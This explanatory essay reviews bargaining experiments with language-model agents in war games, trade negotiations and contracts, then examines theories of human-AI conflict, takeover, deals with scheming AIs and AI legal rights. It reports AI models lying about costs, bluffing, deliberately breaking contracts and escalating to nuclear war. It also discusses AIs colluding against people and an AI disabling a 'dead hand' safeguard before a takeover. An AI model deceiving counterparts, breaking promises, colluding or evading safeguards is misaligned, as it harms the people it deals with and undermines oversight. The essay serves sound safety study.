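| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
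| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All 320 games | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. GPT-5 typically reasoned that attacking ruled out the worst result and might bring the best one. Claude Sonnet treated the first period as a test of whether the other agent would cooperate, and later wrote that an attack would give up a continuing series of good results for a single better one. Neither argument is clearly wrong, because the prompt left out how long the game would last and how much better one result was than another.

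In 25 of the 52 wars, only one side attacked, even though both sides were the same model with the same instructions. An agent therefore couldn't have reliably predicted its opponent's choice even if it had known it was facing a copy of itself.

When the agents knew there were ten periods, every pair fought, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. The agents often reasoned backwards from the last period and concluded that they should attack at once. Kimbrough's students, who mostly didn't reason like this, often kept the peace.

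Adding a third agent made war more likely because each agent now had two others to fear. All three attacked at once in 33 of the 65 wars.

When agents could send messages, the number of wars that began in the first period fell from 51 to 33, and only one war began later. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, so none had read one before these first-period wars began. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from having the option to talk, or from the way the prompt described it. Chupilkin instead thinks messages reduced fighting by letting agents signal and build trust. GPT-5, for example, proposed a rule that either side should announce an attack one round in advance.

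The agents in these games could avoid war only if both held back in every period. They had no prize to divide, no odds of winning and no way to make a binding deal. The experiment is therefore a good test of the gunslingers' problem, but it can't show whether agents who agree on the odds would settle.

### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action, announced its own intended action and then secretly chose what to do. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne placed them on a scale from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words.

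In the nine games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude won all six of its games against the other two models. It recognised that GPT-5.2 would hold back, so it escalated. Predicting its opponent's choices therefore helped Claude take more, rather than leading the two sides to settle.

The forecasts were worst when the scenario set a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight that had one, because it became far more aggressive when it was about to run out of time. In one game it held back for 18 turns. Gemini then predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had relied on its rival's past behaviour just as the rival's incentives were changing. A forecaster could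 make the same mistake about an agent that is about to become much stronger.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated 25 percent of the time. In every game about a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before the balance shifted, as the theory of preventive war predicts. But the rising side had read in the scenario that its opportunity might not come again, so the models may simply have been following the scenario.

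Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that the rules gave them little reason to concede. Every game ended with a winner, and the models could announce intentions and take actions but couldn't sign a treaty, so a model that made a concession lost ground with no guarantee of getting anything in return.

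### Peace offers that hold

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played 54 matches in which each side tried to destroy the other's base. Neither side could see all of its opponent's forces, or how much uranium the opponent had saved for a nuclear bomb. Either side could propose a binding peace, which ended the match immediately as a draw if the other accepted. Models accepted only one of 14 offers.

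The scoring explains most of the models' apparent preference for fighting. A win was worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss nothing, so two evenly matched sides could expect 1.5 points each from fighting and only 1 from peace. A model should have accepted peace only if it thought its chance of winning was below one third. Fighting wasted nothing in this game, so there was usually no bargaining range, and the refusals are weak evidence of how the models would behave in a war that destroyed part of the prize.

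The only accepted offer involved a bluff. DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have the 25 units of uranium needed to launch a bomb, but it had 24. GLM 5.2 had 11 and couldn't check the claim, so it accepted the draw.

Models also accepted only three of 46 proposed ceasefires. A ceasefire stopped ordinary attacks for three turns but still allowed a nuclear launch, so accepting one gave a rival time to finish a bomb. The rules therefore created a commitment problem, and Ricci thinks the models may have recognised this danger.

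### Bargaining with more and less information

Models reach agreement far more often when they negotiate over trade. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how much demand there was for the product. The models agreed 98.9 percent of the time, but took an average of about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. If waiting is costly, as in a strike, this delay wastes 21 to 34 percent of what the two sides could have gained, depending on how patient they are.

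Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested whether models do better when they have no secrets from each other. In one of their games, a seller and a buyer haggle over a single item. In one version, both players know only that some price would benefit them both. In another version, both know what the item costs the seller and what it is worth to the buyer.

Full information led some models to agree more often. GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70 to 93 percent when the two sides could send four messages in total, and Grok 4.7's rose from 80 to 100 percent when they could send six. But the deals became very unequal. On a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 means that one side gets everything, the score for GPT-5.1's deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, or a split of about 94 to 6.

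The side that made the first offer usually benefited. When only one offer and one reply were allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers with full information got 97 percent of the gains if they made the offer and less than 1 percent if the buyer did. Fearon's model predicts a similar split for a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Longer conversations made the deals more even for several models. With six messages, full information improved the overall result for seven of the ten models, counting both how often they agreed and how evenly they split the gains.

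In another of their games, full information prevented some deals. Three buyers and three sellers each named one final price at the same time. A buyer and seller traded only if the buyer offered at least as much as the seller asked. When the models learned everyone's exact costs and values, instead of just how they ranked, the share of possible gains captured fell from 95 to 64 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97 to 62 percent for Grok 4.7. Seven of the other eight models also did worse.

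This happened because sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less. Suppose an item costs the seller $40 and is worth $90 to the buyer. If both know this, the seller might ask for $75 and the buyer might offer $55, and they lose the $50 they could have shared. This is very close to Nash's game of simultaneous demands. The result is some of the clearest evidence from AI models that agents can know exactly what a deal is worth to each side and still make incompatible demands.

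Secrets can also prevent a deal. In one negotiation without shared information, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 told the buyer that an offer of $25 was below its cost, although it had just privately calculated a profit of $2.60. The buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at $26.60 and offered at most $26. The seller refused, and both got nothing.

Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator in a game about trading resources. The mediator, a third copy of the model, was given both sides' exact preferences, which it didn't pass on to either rival, and proposed a trade that either side could reject. For all four models tested this way, the total gain came close to the largest possible. When the two sides negotiated directly in the same markets, they did worse with exact information about each other's preferences than with only a ranking of them. Conditional disclosure also uses a trusted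 process, but here the researchers supplied the true preferences, so neither side could lie to the mediator.

A model can also have all the information it needs and fail to use it. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups, each of which could veto a plan. The representative making the offer could see what every group would get, but only 6 of its 60 offers benefited all three. When Ali also showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, which it could have counted for itself, 31 did. That is about as many as random choice would produce, since two of the four plans helped everyone. The voters approved every plan that helped everyone, and the groups that stood to lose from the other plans vetoed all of them.

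### Promises with and without enforcement

The trades in these experiments took effect once both sides had agreed. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied contracts that the two sides could break. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated catering contracts and agreed in 159 of 162 attempts. In a separate test, the models had to carry out 180 prepared contracts over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. In one part, each model's partner was a program that kept the contract as long as the model did.

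As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90 percent of the contracts without provocation, usually by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke 42 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 29 percent and Gemini 16 percent. Bad luck explains little of this, since a program that tried to comply failed in only 3 percent of cases. The models also broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones. An analysis of their written reasoning, done partly by AI, classed 94 percent of the customers' breaches and 56 percent of the suppliers' as deliberate.

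The original instructions told the models only to maximise their own gains. When Sajja and colleagues told them either not to break a contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between about 3 and 13 percent. A developer can therefore quite easily make these models much more trustworthy. But a rival usually can't see a model's instructions, so it can't tell whether the developer has done so.

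*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* studies agents that can make binding promises. The agents were simple programs that learned by trial and error, not language models. In each round, every agent proposed an action for itself, saw what the others proposed and decided whether to commit. If all committed, the game carried out their proposals. Otherwise, each agent could take any action.

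In a prisoner's dilemma, the *Voluntary Commitment* agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When they had no joint commitment, they learned to betray each other, as did ordinary learning agents that had no way to commit.

A second game offered no deal that would help both sides in a single round, because one agent could gain 2 points only if the other lost 1. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, and each gained half a point per round on average instead of nothing. Taking turns was safe because the game enforced the plan. But these games had fairly obvious cooperative solutions, so they don't show that learning agents would avoid a clash over which of many good deals to choose.

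### Whether more capable models settle more often

Some of these failures should become rarer as models improve. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted, 19 percent of the time, contracts that lost money for one side, and the strongest group never did. Before subtracting losses from delay, the strongest models also captured 99 percent of the available gains, compared with 91 percent for the weakest. Ali's model failed to use a count that it could have made itself, and a better model would probably make and use that count.

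Other comparisons point the opposite way. GPT-5 started more wars than the smaller GPT-5 Mini in Chupilkin's basic game. In the auctions, exact information reduced Claude Opus 5.5's gains by 30 percentage points but the smaller Claude Sonnet 5's by only 2. These pairs of models may differ in many ways besides capability, and Erdogan and colleagues ran every model on a low reasoning setting. But a better reasoner won't necessarily be more peaceful if it uses its ability to work out the most its rival would give up to avoid a fight.

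Much of the fighting and cheating also followed from the rules. Agents who knew when the game would end gained by attacking first, a draw was usually worth less than a fight, and a customer who had received all the food gained by withholding the last payment. A more capable agent with the same instructions would often make the same choices. In these cases, changing the rules or enforcing the promises would probably do more for peace than making the agents smarter.

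Unlike the Munich experiment with students, none of these experiments combined a prize to divide, known odds, a wasteful fight and a binding deal. Researchers could fill this gap cheaply by having pairs of capable models play the Munich game, varying whether deals bind and whether each model can see the other's plans. If the models still fought in a third of the games when deals were binding and both sides knew the odds, it would be hard to argue that better reasoning and forecasts are enough for peace. If they fought only when deals didn't bind, the case for working on enforcement would be much stronger.

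## Whether humans and AI systems could settle a foreseen conflict

In most of the experiments with language models, a model faced a copy of itself or a model of similar ability. People and AI systems would be much less evenly matched. Today people own the computers and can switch an AI off, but a future AI might be able to stop them.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024) applies Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems. Goldstein considers systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason about an opponent and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because they would have no reason to bargain. Most conflicts don't end in war, but Goldstein argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially large between humans and AI.

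### Forecasts that people and AI systems might not share

Developers measure an AI's abilities with tests, but nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. Developers also can't read an AI's plans from its internal workings, and an AI may behave differently outside its training conditions. States can learn from earlier wars between similar armies, but people and AI systems have never fought each other. They might fight over information and parts of the internet rather than land, and biological weapons would not harm software.

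This would matter less if both sides made the same uncertain estimate, but Goldstein doubts that they would. An AI may analyse the same facts by different methods. People may assume that AI will always be an obedient tool, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 percent. If the AI puts its own chance at 30 percent, the two sides can agree on a division only if a war would destroy at least 23 percent of what they are fighting over. Bluffing may also work better than usual, because an AI's real strength is hard to measure.

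Goldstein proposes several remedies that would improve predictions of the outcome: better tests of the abilities that matter in a war, more interpretability research, war games, and AI systems that analyse information much as people do.

### A side that keeps getting stronger

Better forecasts wouldn't solve the commitment problem. Goldstein expects AI to gain power because more data and computing power steadily improve it, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help build better AI. People who foresee this have a reason to start a preventive war while they can still win. The AI can foresee such a war too, so it has a reason to attack first.

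A preventive war by people against an AI system might not look like a war, since a developer can delete or retrain the system. The developer loses little by doing this, so at this stage a settlement wouldn't prevent much loss.

Some of the things humans and AI systems are most likely to bargain over would themselves shift power. For example, an AI would become weaker by accepting a reliable off-switch and stronger by gaining the right to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right shifts some power. That may be too pessimistic, since in Fearon's model concessions that change the odds of winning only slightly don't lead to war, though the weaker side may eventually give up everything. Goldstein would rather remove the problem by capping the growth of AI abilities and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems.

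Goldstein also worries that such a war would be hard to limit. Enemies often observe limits that both recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas, partly because each could answer a violation in kind. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. The lack of limits would make a war worse but might make it less likely to start. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. If these are shares of the prize, two sides that foresee a total war will both prefer any division that gives each more than 10 percent, whereas two sides that foresee a limited war would each need more than 40 percent.

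Goldstein suggests creating boundaries by giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Another idea, from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster that people would destroy if the city were destroyed. Goldstein also recommends more trade, and political rights for AI systems within democracies, which have rarely fought each other. But a shared territory could help AI systems act together, which Goldstein elsewhere hopes to prevent by having developers build them to different designs.

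When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* online, one reader doubted that "human level" covers a wide range of AI abilities. If AI passes quickly from much weaker than people to much stronger, there may be very little time for the two sides to bargain. Another reader doubted that there would be a single human side and a single AI side. Goldstein replied that the argument requires only one AI, or group of AIs, with enough power to compete with states. A third reader compared an AI disaster to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein published the paper in the journal *AI and Society* in July 2025 with its main claims unchanged.

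AI systems have also become more dangerous since 2024. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) mention Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 but considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release to the public.

### When both sides expect the AI to win

Suppose better forecasts removed all disagreement, and both sides knew the AI would win. People, like any side that is sure to lose, could then keep at most as much as the AI would lose by fighting them, and the AI might insist that they keep less.

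A small share could still be a lot. If AI made the economy 1,000 times larger, 1 percent of it would be ten times everything people have now. But people could keep 1 percent only if the damage they could do grew as fast as the economy, and Mohseni expects it to grow more slowly.

One way Salib and Goldstein suggest keeping that damage high is to build a "dead hand" system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. The loss would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people, who can do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. The system wouldn't have to be reliable. If it had a 50 percent chance of destroying 30 percent of the AI's winnings, the AI would expect to lose 15 percent. However, an AI that knew about the system would try to disable it before attacking, and would get better at this as it grew more capable. A false alarm could also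 destroy the chip industry.

People could also bargain with their labour, even if AI did every job better. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and is short of chips. While its chips are controlling repair robots they aren't finding primes, so it may gain by paying people to maintain its servers. Economists call this comparative advantage. The argument fails if the AI is short of something people also need, such as energy. It would then do better to take the electricity people use and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein reply that a more capable AI might end such a shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

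Comparative advantage shows only that the AI would gain from hiring people at some wage. The wage might be too low to live on, and the AI might gain more from the land and materials people use than from their work.

### Settlements that leave people out

If there were several powerful AIs, developers might be able to give each one a reason to betray the rest and side with people, since AIs that don't share people's goals probably don't share each other's either. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* argues that the AIs would ally against people instead. In a comment on it, a reader compared humanity to the leader of a developing country that two rival industrial nations want to exploit. The leader tries to set them against each other, but the two nations communicate better with each other than with the leader and quickly see through the scheme.

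The AIs could do this without any goodwill towards each other. Suppose A and B are equally strong and are competing for resources worth 100, and a war between them would destroy 20. An even division would give A 50. If people joined A and raised its chance of winning to 60 percent, A could expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 from the war before giving people anything. Fighting with human help would be better for A than an even division only if that help raised its chance above 62.5 percent. At 90 percent, A could expect 72, so it could give people up to 22 and still expect at least 50.

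Even then, people would have to trust A to reward them once B was gone, and A would have to trust people not to help B. The two AIs might be able to read each other's code or build a joint successor. People probably can't work out what a superintelligence's code will do, and they can't let an AI inspect their own minds. This is why Yudkowsky expects 20 superintelligences to reach an agreement without humanity. Rival European powers similarly agreed in the 1880s on rules for dividing up Africa without consulting the people who lived there.

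But it isn't clear that AIs could trust each other either, since nobody can yet verify an advanced AI's promises. Goldstein borrows an example from Schelling, in which a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. People could try to keep AIs from coordinating too. In the discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, one reader suggested varying the training data so that successive generations of AI would be less likely to share goals. That would remove one reason for them to help each other, but AIs with different goals could still gain by settling, as A and B do.

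### Paying an AI that is still too weak to win

People are in a better position to make deals with an AI that expects to lose. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers AIs that conspire against their developers but have little chance of taking over the world. Developers could pay such an AI to reveal that its goals differ from theirs and to help guard against later, more dangerous models. In the post's fictional example, set in March 2028, a company has automated all its software engineering but does not know whether the model doing the work is scheming. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the payment as money or computing power.

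The smallest offer an AI would accept depends on its alternatives and on how far it trusts people to keep their promises. The table shows this offer as a share of what the AI would gain from a successful takeover, assuming the AI is risk-neutral and would get nothing if it attempted a takeover and failed, or if people broke their promise.

| Chance that a takeover would succeed | If people are certain to pay | If there is a 50% chance they will pay | If there is a 25% chance they will pay |
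|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | No payment is enough |

An AI could settle for much less if each extra unit of resources meant less to it than the last, as the same reader pointed out. If its utility grew with the square root of its resources, the 8 percent in the first row would fall to about 0.6 percent.

Early AIs have good reason to doubt human promises. Developers control much of what an AI sees and remembers, so it can't easily tell a real offer from a test, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains. The post discusses when developers should refrain from lying to AIs so that their offers will be believable. Another option is a trust, in which human trustees hold assets and use them to further the AI's interests. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that people can complete soon,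 in a way the AI can verify, rather than promises about the distant future. These deals may not attract an AI that wants influence over the distant future, but they leave people much less time to change their minds.

In November 2025, Anthropic made a related promise to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so that it could run a retired model again. Anthropic asked for nothing in return, so this wasn't a deal. A model would also find it hard to check whether the company had kept its word.

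### Rights to own property and make contracts

Salib and Goldstein want the law to make human promises to AI more believable by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations can. In their model, people and an AI each get 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without some change both attack.

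People and the AI couldn't solve this by signing a contract not to fight, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue the other for breaking it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. People could break that promise too, and they give something up by keeping it. Such a right might let people exploit the AI, getting 3,500 for themselves and leaving it 1,500, which is more than it would get from a war. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share with the AI. They would have to give it more than 1,000 to keep it from attacking, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

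Trade creates new value for both sides to share. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a contract of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each gains more than 5,000 over 1,667 trades, so two sides that expect to keep trading do better than they could by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation and write that, in general, including it would only increase the number of trades needed. But if future trades are discounted heavily enough, no number of them is enough. If each trade is worth 0.999 times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. The discount factor has to be above 0.9994 for trading to be worth more than attacking. A risk of more than 0.06 percent per trade that trading will stop for good would have the same effect. The numbers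 are only illustrative, and larger trades would help, but the argument works only if both sides are very patient and expect a very long relationship.

Accurate prediction could make conflict more likely. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation survives in their model only if trading has no fixed end. Suppose both sides can predict the date after which the AI will gain nothing from people. In the last round before that date, each would rather get 5,000 from a surprise attack than 3 from a trade. If they reason backwards from that round, both attack immediately. The models in Chupilkin's games often reasoned this way when the last period was known. The two sides might keep the peace for much longer if neither knew when the AI would stop needing people.

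Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could expect to become thousands of times more productive than the other, so the cases are weak evidence about an AI that could.

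### Objections to AI rights

An AI with property could buy computers, weapons or political influence, and so speed up the shift in power that makes a deal difficult. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could turn an AI that people had some chance of defeating into one they couldn't defeat. They reply that their model predicts an immediate war without rights, so at worst rights delay it. But if that prediction is wrong, and people could have kept control of the AI without granting it rights, then granting them would have created an avoidable danger.

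To reduce the danger, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. They would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely and the right to keep their activities private, since secrecy would make their strength harder to judge. Regulators could require the systems to report how they use computing power and to hand over copies of their weights. Fines could deter an AI that owns property, because it has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would base the fines on how much power a violation could bring the AI, because the violation might do no immediate harm.

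A fine deters an AI only while someone can make it pay. Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI would have no reason to keep its contracts if it were powerful enough to ignore the courts and had nothing to gain from trade. AI rights might therefore keep the peace for a time without protecting people if the AI later reaches that point.

People might not keep their side of a bargain either. Salib and Goldstein argue that people would probably override AI rights if an AI attempted a takeover and failed. They mean this to reassure critics who fear that rights would be hard to take back, but other AIs can foresee it too. If people would take away every AI's rights because of what one AI did, those rights give a peaceful AI less reason to rely on human promises.

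Some opponents reject AI personhood regardless of its effect on safety. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, writes that the American legal tradition reserved rights such as freedom of speech for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. He warns that courts could extend some form of personhood to AI by analogy with corporations, the same analogy Salib and Goldstein use to argue for AI rights. Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious, and they take no firm position on political rights, but this may not satisfy people who object to any legal status for a machine. A trust run by people might satisfy them, since the trustees would own the property and sign the contracts, but the AI would then have to rely on the trustees to act in its interests.
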